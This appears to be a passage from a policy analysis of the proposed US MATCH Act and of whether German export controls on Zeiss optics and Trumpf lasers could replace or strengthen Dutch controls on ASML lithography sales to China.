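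Later House texts go further and list the types of component in which the German firms specialise. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the replacement text that Baumgartner offered in committee, requires officials to assess components "such as" certain radio frequency power generators, optics and lasers. Trumpf makes such generators for chip equipment as well as lasers, so the list covers two of its product lines. Under the version that Baumgartner proposed for the defence bill in June, including these components would be easier than leaving them out, because officials who omitted them would have to explain why and certify that the government had no contrary information.

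The bill's supporters seldom mention Germany. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, complains that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. The bill affects Germany more because of how it defines components than because of any public campaign against Zeiss or Trumpf.

### What Berlin would have to change in 150 days

Officials would have 60 days after the bill became law to draw up the list of equipment and factories. Talks with allies would start at once. After 150 days, officials would have to tell Congress whether all allied supplier countries had adopted matching controls, and name any that had not. They could extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards such controls. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or 28 August with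 the full extension.

Germany already meets part of the standard by requiring a BAFA licence for exports to China of Zeiss's EUV mirrors and its lenses for the more precise immersion DUV machines, but four gaps would remain.

- The bill covers all immersion DUV machines, however accurately they align one layer with the next. The EU list covers only those with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better.
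- Germany would have to refuse the licences as a matter of policy. BAFA now decides case by case.
- The controls would have to include servicing. The bill's definition takes in repair, calibration, training, software updates and remote advice, most of which need no licence under EU rules if the customer makes civilian chips.
- For certain Chinese facilities, Germany would have to block every applicable item, whether or not it is chipmaking equipment.

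The fourth gap would be the hardest to close. The facilities include advanced chip factories, any plant that Huawei has ever owned and the plants of Chinese toolmakers. Since nearly every modern machine contains chips, "applicable item" could include a Zeiss microscope or a Trumpf machine for cutting sheet metal. BAFA cannot refuse a licence for goods that don't need one, and the EU's catch-all control does not extend to ordinary chipmaking. To control these exports, Berlin would need a new legal basis, or at least a national list entry broad enough to cover them.

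Countrywide controls would not apply to non-Chinese companies' existing factories in China, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an. An ally may also use different rules if they have "the same practical effect". Germany could add lenses to its national list within days, but a common EU rule would take longer. The last large addition to the EU list took effect 176 days after the member states told the Commission they agreed, nearly four weeks longer than the bill's deadline allows.

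### What would happen if Berlin missed the deadline

If Germany did not match the American controls, BIS would have to apply US rules to covered equipment and components exported from Germany. It could do so directly, by claiming jurisdiction over the German products under the foreign direct product rule. The committee text also suggests removing existing exemptions for allied supplier countries. The December 2024 list is the obvious one to change, though the text does not name it.

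BIS could also act indirectly by restricting what foreign companies do with essential American parts. It could allow an American supplier to sell components to Trumpf only for lasers that will not go to China. This would matter most for a product with a weak connection to the US, such as a bare mirror. BIS would not have to prove that the mirror itself was subject to US law if it could put conditions on something else that Zeiss or ASML needed.

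Once the fallback took effect, the committee text would also require BIS to write to the chief executives of firms that make the listed equipment and components in allied countries, setting out their obligations and the penalties. BIS would not need the German government's approval to write to Zeiss and Trumpf. Under the US law that the text cites, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

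The fallback also covers servicing. Anyone who repaired an applicable item at one of the restricted Chinese facilities would need an American licence, which BIS would refuse under the original bill. The Netherlands still lets ASML do much of this work, so the rule would affect ASML first. It would affect Zeiss if a lens needed repair in Germany or ASML asked Zeiss engineers for help.

BIS could lift its controls once an ally adopted matching ones, and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own. Germany could therefore regain control over its exports only by maintaining controls that Washington considered strict enough. American officials would also look at individual licensing decisions, because lax administration counts as a weakening under the committee text.

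### The bill's versions and its status in December 2026

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. It puts more weight on diplomacy, including "positive incentives" for allies. The House committee text gives allies more time. In June, Baumgartner filed a similar text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as a proposed addition to the annual defence policy bill.

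| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, 22 April | House defence amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Licence decisions | Refusal | Refusal | Presumption of refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| Optics and lasers mentioned | No | No | Yes | Yes |
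| Expiry | After 5 years | None | After 5 years | After 5 years |

The original House and Senate bills differ in ways that could matter to Berlin, though ChinaTalk calls them identical in substance. Under the Senate bill, officials would judge each country separately. Before applying US rules to Germany, they would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially undermine American security. This would make it easier for an administration to spare Germany. The Senate bill also keeps a product off the list only if China makes enough of it to meet 75 percent of current demand from all the countries of concern, a level China is far from reaching in EUV optics.

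The June amendment is narrower than the April bill in that it no longer names Huawei and the chipmaker Hua Hong, though it keeps Chinese toolmakers and three large chipmakers already under US restrictions. It is stricter on German optics because it would put the components in entry 3B001 on the list outright, and officials could no longer remove them.

One clause in the House committee text and the June amendment is hard to interpret. It says the law does not direct officials to adopt unilateral controls where an ally's controls lack the same practical effect. The clause is probably meant to keep American companies from facing stricter rules than foreign ones. Read literally, it could also give a reluctant administration an argument for not using the fallback.

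The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) cited several unnamed sources as saying that the Senate's main package of amendments to its defence bill would include the act. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 to 206, MeriTalk reported. It is unclear whether that bill contained Baumgartner's amendment. American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter urging congressional leaders to keep the chip provisions in the final law.

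Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December. 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that lawmakers were trying to put it into the 2027 defence bill and hold a final vote before the holiday recess. 葉 gives the deadline for allies as 150 days, as in the original bills, but the later House texts allow 240. Until Congress settles the wording, Berlin can't know how long it would have or whether the law would expire.

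### The sponsors' case and the Dutch objections

The bill's sponsors want to close the gap between American and allied controls. In *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Congresswoman Maggie Goodlander, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation accuses foreign suppliers of filling orders that American companies must turn down. Both arguments have some force, since one country's controls achieve little if the customer can buy the same tool from another. They apply less to EUV optics, which neither Germany nor the Netherlands supplies to Chinese chipmakers.

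The Dutch government objects to American law applying outside the United States and insists that each country should decide on its own exports. In November, members of the Dutch parliament backed this position, and some called for European measures to protect companies like ASML, according to a Digitimes report carried by the Chinese site ifeng. ASML called the bill a bad idea that would speed up China's development of its own machines. The company has an interest in opposing the bill because China accounts for about 20 percent of its sales.

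According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, while JPMorgan, as cited by 葉, expects ASML's revenue to be 10 percent lower in 2028. Zeiss would also lose sales because ASML would order less from it.

ASML's warning about Chinese competitors is plausible for some equipment. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close to the state of the art, and that many of the engineers who service foreign machines in China are Chinese and could keep servicing them for new employers. It describes no comparable replacement for ASML's lithography machines. If that is right, the bill would hurt Chinese chipmakers most in lithography, where German optics matter, at least for some years.

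### Whether German companies would obey

US rules work in Germany only if companies there follow them. *A Chip War Made in Germany?* (2024), by Julian Germann and colleagues, found that three German semiconductor companies delayed complying with US controls even though they depended on US technology. This suggests that such dependence does not guarantee prompt compliance, but the study did not include Zeiss or Trumpf, so it provides no direct evidence about EUV parts.

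Zeiss would probably have less room to delay, because it sells its complete lithography optics only to ASML. ASML has factories and thousands of suppliers to protect, and it makes part of its EUV light source in California. If ASML complied with the rule, its machines would stay out of China, and so would the Zeiss optics and Trumpf drive lasers inside them, whether or not the German companies agreed. ASML's compliance would not affect the two companies' other products, such as microscopes and cutting machines, which they sell to Chinese customers themselves.

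German law could complicate compliance with US law. Section 7 of the Foreign Trade Ordinance bars companies in Germany from declaring in a business deal that they are taking part in a boycott of another state. An American supplier might ask Trumpf to promise in writing that no laser will go to certain Chinese factories. A promise about particular goods and buyers may not amount to a boycott of China, but Trumpf's lawyers would want to settle that question before it signed.

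European governments have successfully resisted such a rule before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies, including the West German turbine maker AEG-Kanis, from supplying equipment with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would probably provoke a weaker reaction, because Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, whereas the chip controls threaten the sales of particular companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments have also tacitly accepted some use of the foreign direct product rule against smuggling. To resist again, the German government would have to ask Zeiss and Trumpf to risk their access to American technology for the sake of customers in China.

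## Could German controls replace the Dutch controls on complete machines?

If the Dutch government licensed the export of an EUV machine to China, the German government probably could not block that one sale. It has no vote on the export of a machine from Veldhoven, and EU law lets it require a licence for parts sent to another member state only if they will not be made into something new there. It could still hold back German parts for a while, but that would also affect ASML's customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and it would probably lose in court.

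### What The Hague controls

The Netherlands has licensed an EUV machine for China once. The Trump administration wanted to block the sale, according to the Reuters investigation summarised in *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China*, but a US Commerce Department audit found that American parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine's value, too little for US law to apply. The administration pressed the Dutch government instead, which let the licence lapse after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House and was shown an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Netherlands is not known to have granted another since 2019. In 2026 American officials were concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China anyway. ASML denied it, and the Commerce Department did not comment on whether it had evidence, according to Verdict.

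The Dutch extended their controls on immersion DUV machines in steps. In 2023 they began to require a licence for the NXT:2000i and later models. Around the end of that year they partly revoked an existing licence for two of these, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers (ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024)). On 7 September 2024 they added the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for which ASML had until then applied to Washington for licences (ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024)). The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) describes this as a practical step that should ease tension between the two governments.

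The current Dutch list dates from November 2025, when the EU took over the controls on the more precise machines. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), the order in the Dutch government gazette, keeps national controls on immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. Together, the two lists cover the following:

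| Machine | List | Specially designed parts | Software for use | Know-how for use and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Immersion DUV, overlay up to 1.50 nm | EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Immersion DUV, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Dutch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column shows that, oddly, instructions for repairing an older, less accurate machine are on a control list, but those for repairing a better one are not. This probably happened by accident when the entries were moved, because the EU's entry on chipmaking technology covers only development and production.

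The Dutch order also covers equipment that raises the output of either kind of immersion machine by at least 1 percent, so ASML needs a licence to sell a Chinese factory even a modest speed upgrade.

These rules give the Dutch government considerable control over servicing. An ASML engineer can fly to China without a licence, but may need one for the replacement lens, the diagnostic software and, for older machines, the repair manual. The EU's exemption for the minimum information needed to repair a licensed machine also applies to the Dutch list, so the control on manuals probably matters most for machines that Chinese factories bought before those machines required a licence. In April 2024, the Dutch government rejected an American request to end all servicing of restricted machines, Bloomberg reported.

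A government can still approve exports that require a licence. In April 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee, wrote to the US secretary of state that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). It is unclear whether those machines needed a Dutch licence.

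### A licence that Berlin opposes

Suppose The Hague again agreed to license an EUV machine for a Chinese chipmaker, and Berlin wanted to stop it. That would reverse their positions in 2024, when the Dutch were already restricting sales and Germany was reluctant to join them. But the Dutch did grant such a licence once, and according to Reuters, Washington objected, not Berlin.

Berlin would have several ways to intervene in the licensing procedure, all of them weak.

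- It could object. A German objection binds The Hague only if the goods are or will be in Germany, and the complete machine is in Veldhoven. If ASML wanted to send the drive laser to China straight from Ditzingen, Berlin could block that shipment, but ASML could send the laser through Veldhoven.
- It could invoke its essential security interests and ask The Hague to refuse. After non-binding talks, the Dutch could still grant the licence, as long as they notified the European Commission and the other member states.
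- It could point to an earlier German refusal. The Dutch must consult any member state that has refused an "essentially identical transaction", but they can still decide differently if they explain why. No German company sells EUV machines, so BAFA is unlikely to have refused anything identical.
- It could stop the machine at a German airport if it suspected that the Dutch had overlooked relevant information. If The Hague stood by its licence, German customs would have to release the machine after 10 working days, or 30 in exceptional cases. ASML could avoid even this delay by flying from Amsterdam.

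That leaves the parts. Berlin could stop the sale by withholding them only if four premises held:

- ASML needs the German parts.
- Berlin may lawfully restrict their transfer to the Netherlands.
- Berlin can withhold parts for one customer without withholding them from all.
- ASML cannot use parts it already has.

The first premise is sound for at least several years for Trumpf's laser, and for longer for Zeiss's mirrors. The other three are doubtful.

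### Article 11(2) and assembly in Veldhoven

Article 11(2) of the European Union's dual-use regulation lets a member state require a licence for goods on their way to another member state, even if they are not among the especially sensitive items in Annex IV. The transfer must meet three conditions:

- The seller or the authority knows that the goods' final destination is outside the EU.
- A direct export from the first state to that destination would need a licence, and no general or global licence covers it.
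- Nobody will process or work the goods in the receiving state, as the EU's customs code defines this.

Germany has adopted such a rule in section 11 of its Foreign Trade Ordinance, and the Netherlands can impose one in individual cases, according to the Official Journal of the European Union.

A set of mirrors for a machine bound for China could meet the first two conditions. Zeiss might not know which customer the machine was for, but the German government could learn of the sale from the Dutch government or the press. Zeiss would also need an individual licence to export the mirrors directly to China.

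The second condition limits the rule to certain destinations. Berlin could not use it for mirrors going into a machine for Intel in Oregon, because the EU's main general licence already allows exports to the United States. It could use the rule for mirrors in machines going to Taiwan or South Korea, unless Zeiss held a global licence covering those countries. A machine for Intel's factory in Ireland would not meet the first condition, because it stays in the EU.

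The third condition is the obstacle. The regulation refers to Article 60(2) of the Union Customs Code, which determines the country of origin of goods made in more than one country. Goods originate where they last underwent substantial, economically justified processing or working, in a company equipped for the purpose, that results in a new product or represents an important stage of manufacture. In a 1989 case about typewriters that the Japanese company Brother had assembled in Taiwan, the European Court of Justice ruled that simple assembly doesn't confer origin, but that assembly can if it is the decisive stage, at which the use of the parts becomes definite and the product gets its specific qualities.

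ASML's work in Veldhoven goes beyond simple assembly. It spends months turning the parts into a machine that can print chips, which none of the parts can do alone. On a natural reading, this is an important stage of manufacture, so Germany cannot require a licence for the mirrors under Article 11(2).

Berlin's best counterargument is that the regulation's test is whether *the items* themselves will be worked, and ASML only bolts the mirrors into a larger machine without touching their surfaces. However, the customs code elsewhere counts fitting goods to other goods as a way of working them. The purpose of the condition also weakens Berlin's argument, because it is meant to separate goods that merely pass through another member state from goods that a manufacturer there uses, and ASML is clearly a manufacturer.

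The drive laser is a closer case because it stands apart from the rest of the machine, usually on the floor below, and sends its beam up through a tube. If ASML only stored and tested the laser in Veldhoven before sending it to China in separate crates, a court might find that it had not been processed there. Berlin's legal position would then be stronger for the laser than for the mirrors, although the laser is easier to replace. ASML could answer that the laser is part of a machine it builds and sells as a whole. It could also do more of the integration in Veldhoven, though Berlin might object that work done only to avoid the need for a licence is not economically justified.

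Article 11(2) fits spare parts best. If Zeiss sent ASML a replacement lens for an immersion DUV machine in China and ASML forwarded it unchanged, the transfer would meet all three conditions, provided the lens was on a control list. BAFA could then require a licence and refuse to grant one. So the German government has some say over repairs to machines already in China, at least where the parts come from Germany and ASML passes them on unchanged.

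Even where Article 11(2) applies, Germany must not treat a transfer within the EU more strictly than an export of the same goods. It could refuse a transfer of mirrors bound for China, because it would refuse the direct export too, but it could not refuse to transfer mirrors for a machine bound for Taiwan while letting Zeiss ship the same mirrors there directly.

### National security exceptions

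Berlin could also argue that national security overrides the ordinary rules. Article 36 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows restrictions on trade between member states for reasons of public security. The preamble to the dual-use regulation acknowledges that member states keep this right for transfers of certain items.

The Court of Justice's 1991 judgment in the Richardt case helps Germany. A French company was sending equipment for making memory circuits to the Soviet Union through Luxembourg, where customs seized it. The court accepted that public security includes a country's external security, and that Luxembourg could require its own permit for strategic goods passing through.

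Since then, the EU has adopted common rules for dual-use goods, including Article 11 on transfers. Where EU law regulates a subject in full, a government cannot use Article 36 to justify further restrictions. The German government would have to argue that Article 11 allows other measures, and then that withholding the mirrors was necessary and proportionate. The Dutch government would reply that it had examined the same sale under the same criteria and found it safe.

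Two other exceptions fit even less well. Article 346 covers arms, munitions and war material, which do not include EUV optics. Article 347 covers war and international tension that threatens to lead to war. It could become relevant if China attacked Taiwan, but the Dutch government would then be very unlikely to license EUV machines for China.

Germany could gain time even with a weak legal case. Zeiss would have to obey a six-month order from the economy ministry until a court suspended it. Zeiss could ask a German court for emergency relief, and the Netherlands or the Commission could take Germany to the Court of Justice, which can act within weeks or months. In 2021, the Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop mining lignite at Turów less than three months after the Czech government had sued. Poland kept mining, even after the court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day. Germany could also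 ignore an order about the mirrors, but it would then be openly defying a court whose authority it usually defends.

### Promises about the end user

Berlin could try to get the same result through a contract in which ASML promises Zeiss not to build Zeiss optics into any machine for China. BAFA often obtains such promises from foreign buyers through end-use statements, but it has no occasion to ask for one when Zeiss delivers to ASML in Veldhoven without a licence, so Berlin could only persuade Zeiss to insist on the promise.

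It is not publicly known whether Zeiss's contracts with ASML contain such a promise. Zeiss would have little reason to demand one from the only buyer of its complete lithography optics. If ASML broke it, Zeiss could claim damages or stop delivering, but BAFA could not punish ASML for breaking a private contract.

Being made in Germany is also not enough to bring a Zeiss mirror under German export law. For dual-use goods, neither Germany nor the EU has rules like the American ones on foreign products with American parts. Once the mirror is in ASML's machine, ASML exports the machine under a Dutch licence.

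Germany has far more power over parts for weapons, because military goods need a licence even within the EU. After the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia, including German parts for weapons assembled in other countries. This delayed British plans to supply Eurofighter jets and Meteor missiles, and the British government protested. Germany relaxed the ban for joint projects in March 2019. In October 2019 it agreed with France that it would normally not object to exports of French weapons if German parts made up less than 20 percent of their value.

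Germany can therefore veto an ally's finished product where the law requires a licence for the parts. The episode also suggests that Berlin finds such a veto hard to maintain, since it gave way to partners within months even though the buyer was controversial and the goods were weapons.

### One set of mirrors is as good as another

Even if Berlin could lawfully withhold parts, it could not choose which customer goes without a machine. ASML builds many machines of the same model, and a set of mirrors made for one will generally fit another. If Berlin withheld a set meant for a Chinese customer's machine, ASML could build that machine with a set already on its way for a Taiwanese order. Berlin would reduce ASML's output by one machine, but ASML and The Hague would decide which customer had to wait.

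To block parts for only some of ASML's customers, Berlin would need to track each set by serial number and ensure that ASML used it only for the declared customer. That would require ASML's cooperation, or at least a credible threat to cut off all deliveries if ASML cheated. ASML would have little reason to cooperate if the Dutch government had approved the sale.

The same problem makes parts already in Veldhoven important. ASML's stock of German parts is not public, but a rough estimate is possible. At about 65 EUV machines a year, ASML finishes 1.25 a week. If each takes 22 weeks to build, the number under construction at any time is

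1.25 × 22 = 27.5

or about 27. If the optics arrive halfway through on average, ASML has a complete set for 13 or 14 of these machines, besides any in storage. One would be enough for China. Faster assembly would lower the figure, but even at 15 weeks it would be around nine.

Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls* offers some indirect support. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company's supply planning and long production cycles let it absorb temporary disruptions. But he was talking about rare earths, which are easier to stockpile than mirrors that take months to make.

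Germany would have to block the parts before they reached ASML and keep blocking them until ASML's stock ran out. By then, ASML could already have shipped a machine to China. To prevent even one delivery, Germany would have to keep ASML from holding a complete set of parts, which would stop production for all customers.

### What a full stop would do to other chipmakers

If Germany stopped exporting parts, factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would keep running at first, because the machines they already own would still work. ASML could also keep finishing machines for perhaps two or three months with the optics it had. After that, deliveries would end, and the industry would receive about 16 fewer new machines every three months at the 2026 rate. Even at the lower output of 2025, three months without deliveries would delay about €2.9 billion of ASML's sales.

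A missing machine costs its owner much more than the purchase price. Suppose that an EUV machine exposes 150 wafers an hour on average, including downtime. In a month of 30 days that makes

150 × 24 × 30 = 108,000 exposures

An advanced processor may need EUV light for around 20 of its layers, so the machine's 108,000 exposures a month are enough for 5,400 finished wafers. About 60 of the largest AI processors fit on a wafer, so one machine can handle more than 300,000 processors a month before defects. Sixteen missing machines would reduce capacity by 86,400 wafers a month. The real loss would be smaller if a factory was also short of other equipment or had spare EUV capacity.

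The delay would affect Taiwan mainly through TSMC, which makes most of the world's leading AI processors and needs new EUV machines for each new factory. In South Korea, Samsung needs EUV for both processors and memory chips, and SK hynix needs it for memory. Memory chips use EUV for far fewer layers than processors, so each machine serves more wafers. At five layers, one machine serves 21,600 wafers a month, and a single late delivery can hold up four times as many wafers as in a processor factory. Memory makers could print some of those layers with immersion DUV machines and multiple exposures, at higher cost. In the United States, Intel and the American factories of TSMC and Samsung would have to wait for machines while the US government was trying to bring chipmaking back to the country.

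Much of the effect of a German export stop would be delay rather than permanent loss. Zeiss could keep polishing mirrors and store them. But once Berlin lifted the stop, ASML could build machines only as fast as its factory allowed, so customers would wait longer than the stop had lasted.

Blocking exports of spare parts as well would be far more damaging. Tin from the light source gradually dirties the collector mirror, which has to be cleaned or replaced, and the lasers need new modules. Without these parts, existing machines would lose output and eventually stop, starting in the factories with the smallest stocks of spares. A ban on all Zeiss optics would also affect DUV machines. Berlin could limit the damage by exempting spare parts and DUV lenses, but fewer allies would then have an urgent reason to press The Hague to withdraw its licence.

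Germany's own industry would probably suffer less at first. Tordoir and Meyers point out that Europe's direct demand for chips comes mostly from carmakers and machine builders, which can use less advanced chips. The first German company hurt would be Zeiss SMT, whose sales to ASML averaged about €85 million a week in 2025.

### A blunt veto at most

The German government cannot lawfully veto exports of complete EUV machines, whether to China alone or to all buyers. It can selectively block goods shipped directly from Germany to China, and probably spare parts that ASML only forwards. In practice, it could also stop ASML's production for as long as it was willing to ignore Dutch protests, American anger and possibly a court order. Threatening to do so might be useful, but the Dutch government would know that carrying out the threat would hurt TSMC, Samsung and Intel long before it hurt a Chinese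 chipmaker that had never had an EUV machine.

German controls would be an even poorer replacement for the Dutch ones on DUV. Chinese factories already own many immersion machines with Zeiss lenses, and ASML provides most of what keeps those machines running, including software, upgrades, engineers and parts from thousands of suppliers. If the Netherlands freely licensed all of this, Germany could still withhold German lenses, but it could not block ASML's software updates.

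A rule binding both countries would have to come from the EU. The Council could ban exports of EUV machines to China through sanctions, but that requires unanimity, so the Dutch government could block it. Tordoir and Meyers argue for moving more decisions on economic security to the EU level, partly because Washington and Beijing could then put less pressure on individual governments. This would also give the German government a say in ASML's exports, which it does not get from hosting the suppliers, and the Dutch government a say in BAFA's decisions on Zeiss and Trumpf.

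## Could German controls strengthen the Dutch controls?

German controls could strengthen the Dutch ones, more for DUV than for EUV. Dutch licensing of complete machines does not stop a Chinese toolmaker from buying German parts directly, salvaging them from old machines or hiring the people who know how to make them. For EUV, Germany already requires a licence for the mirrors, the drive laser and the know-how to produce them. The remaining gaps are mostly in spare lenses for less accurate DUV machines, repair know-how and ordinary industrial parts.

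### China's EUV prototype

In early 2025 Chinese engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The machine, which fills nearly a whole factory floor, was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip when the report appeared that December. Most of the details come from two anonymous people familiar with the project, and Chinese authorities did not respond to questions. Huawei coordinates the work of thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes.

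The prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss, the two people said. A state optics institute in Changchun brought EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. A mirror whose shape is wrong by a few nanometres still reflects light, so a team can produce and steer EUV light long before it can print a circuit.

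Reuters does not give the power of the prototype's light source. The best public figures for a Chinese source come from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up whose connection to the Shenzhen project, if any, is unknown. Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026) reports that the company showed a 15-watt prototype in October 2026 and claimed that 90 percent of it was made in China. The company's product page lists a 1,000-watt drive laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation, but EconoTimes could not verify that the page describes the model on display (*Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026).

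If these figures are right, the source turns

15 W ÷ 1,000 W = 1.5 percent

of the laser's power into EUV light. That is about the same share as in ASML's 600-watt source, assuming both companies measure the output at the same point. Langdao's source is weak mostly because its laser has one fortieth of the power of Trumpf's. With so little light, a machine that now exposes 150 wafers an hour would manage about four. A stronger laser would also bring more heat and more tin debris, and a fab needs a source that runs all year, not for four days.

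Langdao may not intend this model for printing chips. Its product page describes a low-power source, and such sources can be used to inspect masks. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, compares Langdao's source to the work of Esol, a Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection systems. He told Jo (2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*) that Esol could make a similar announcement and it would mean little for commercial chip production.

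German controls on the drive laser may matter less for such prototypes than for production machines. A 1,000-watt carbon dioxide laser is below the EU list's limit for short pulses, so it would need a licence only if its maker had specially designed it for lithography. Chinese researchers have also made EUV light with solid-state lasers rather than carbon dioxide ones. If that approach can be scaled up, China may never need a laser like Trumpf's.

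### From 2028 to the 2040s

Forecasts for Chinese EUV lithography differ by about 15 years, partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Experts cited by Jo | A viable EUV machine | Not before about 2036 |
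| Frank Rohmund, head of Zeiss's semiconductor business | A Chinese EUV machine | About 2041 |
| ASML's own pace, counted from the Shenzhen prototype | Commercial chips | About 2043 |

The last row is a simple projection from ASML's history. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first chips made with its EUV machines went on sale in 2019. The same 18-year gap, counted from early 2025, would end in 2043. China should be faster because it knows that the technology works and can study ASML's solutions, although ASML had the advantage of working with Zeiss. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that Chinese success was only a question of time.

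*자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과* (Kwon, 2026) reports that Rohmund called 15 years a "reasonable estimate" in a September 2026 interview with Bloomberg TV, but said China's progress was hard to measure. He knows better than almost anyone how hard the optics are to make. He also has a commercial reason to say that nobody will soon match them, because that reassures customers and investors.

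The early and late dates can both be right. Engineers might print a few working chips in 2030 and still need another decade to build a machine that prints them cheaply enough to sell. A government willing to pay for low yields could use the machine before a company could, which matters if the chips are for weapons or a small number of AI systems.

### What Zeiss and Trumpf sell in China

Neither company is known to sell EUV parts in China. In July 2026 a Trumpf spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company does not supply strategically significant products to the country. A Zeiss spokesperson said only that the company was in regular contact with German and European authorities and that legal requirements guided this cooperation. They were responding to a report that German officials were looking for China's economic weak points. *Tysklands hemliga drag mot Kina* (Colliander, 2026) dates that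 report to 28 July.

Trumpf's statement fits what is known of its business there, which is mostly in machines for cutting and bending metal. But "strategically significant" has no legal definition, and Trumpf also makes power generators for chipmaking equipment. Chinese makers of etching tools would be likely customers for these, although no published data show how many they buy. A generator may be hard for a toolmaker to replace even if it is too ordinary for the EU control list.

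Both companies also manufacture in China. Tordoir and Meyers estimated in 2024 that 15 percent of Zeiss's workforce and 9 percent of Trumpf's were there. Zeiss makes industrial measuring machines in Shanghai and lenses, including medical ones, in Guangzhou. If a Chinese toolmaker buys a measuring machine from the Shanghai factory, BAFA has no export to license unless Zeiss sends listed parts or know-how from Germany.

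Zeiss probably earns more from Chinese chipmaking through ASML than through direct sales. ASML bought €4.41 billion of goods and services from the Zeiss SMT group in 2025 and makes about 20 percent of its own sales in China. If the same share of Zeiss's sales to ASML depended on Chinese customers, it would be worth about €900 million. The true figure may be quite different, since those customers buy no EUV machines, but Zeiss clearly has a financial interest in continued DUV sales to China.

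### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

A German company needs a licence to supply a part specially designed for an EUV machine or a more precise immersion DUV machine, even if the machine's maker is Chinese. The EU list also covers certain computer-controlled machines that polish non-spherical optics, including those that use ion beams. This control may matter more than the one on mirrors, because polishing equipment could help a toolmaker make mirrors for many machines.

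Thousands of parts below this level, such as pumps, valves, motors, sensors and standard lasers, were not designed for lithography. Suppliers in Germany can sell most of them to a Chinese toolmaker without a licence as long as they know of no weapons-related or military use. Berlin could put particular parts on its national list. It could also try to require companies to report the sale of any part to a Chinese maker of lithography machines. Such a rule would cover parts nobody had thought to list, but suppliers would have to find out what their customers build.

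There is little public evidence of German companies supplying China's EUV programme. Reuters mentions export-restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon in the Shenzhen prototype, but none from Germany. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. Tordoir and Meyers describe direct purchases from ASML's suppliers as a step China could take, not one they have observed.

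The evidence for Chinese chipmaking in general is somewhat stronger. The China Project's *China’s semiconductor industry can’t quit German optics* describes continued dependence on German suppliers and warns that a lithography component from a Chinese company may contain foreign parts. The same doubt applies to Langdao's claim of 90 percent, because the Chinese components could contain imported ones. The remaining tenth could also include the parts hardest to make.

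### Spare parts for DUV machines in China

Chinese fabs own many immersion DUV machines with Zeiss lenses. The more precise of these lenses are on the EU list. For the less accurate machines that only the Dutch list covers, BAFA can rely on that list to require a licence, but it has to inform the exporter case by case.

A matching entry on Germany's national list would turn this into a standing requirement. The change would be modest, since the German government can add an entry within days and the Dutch government has already done the technical work. It would also settle whether the requirement applies to parts that ASML forwards unchanged from Germany to China, over which BAFA may have authority under the EU rules on transfers. Also controlling lenses for dry DUV machines would make little sense while neither country's lithography controls cover those machines.

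Spare parts reach Chinese fabs, mostly from ASML and legally. It is less clear how many of these parts German companies ship there directly. The American request in 2024 that Zeiss pull back from shipping optical components to China suggests that US officials believed such shipments were taking place, but they gave no quantities in public. Lenses also last for years, so a ban on replacements would affect production slowly and unevenly.

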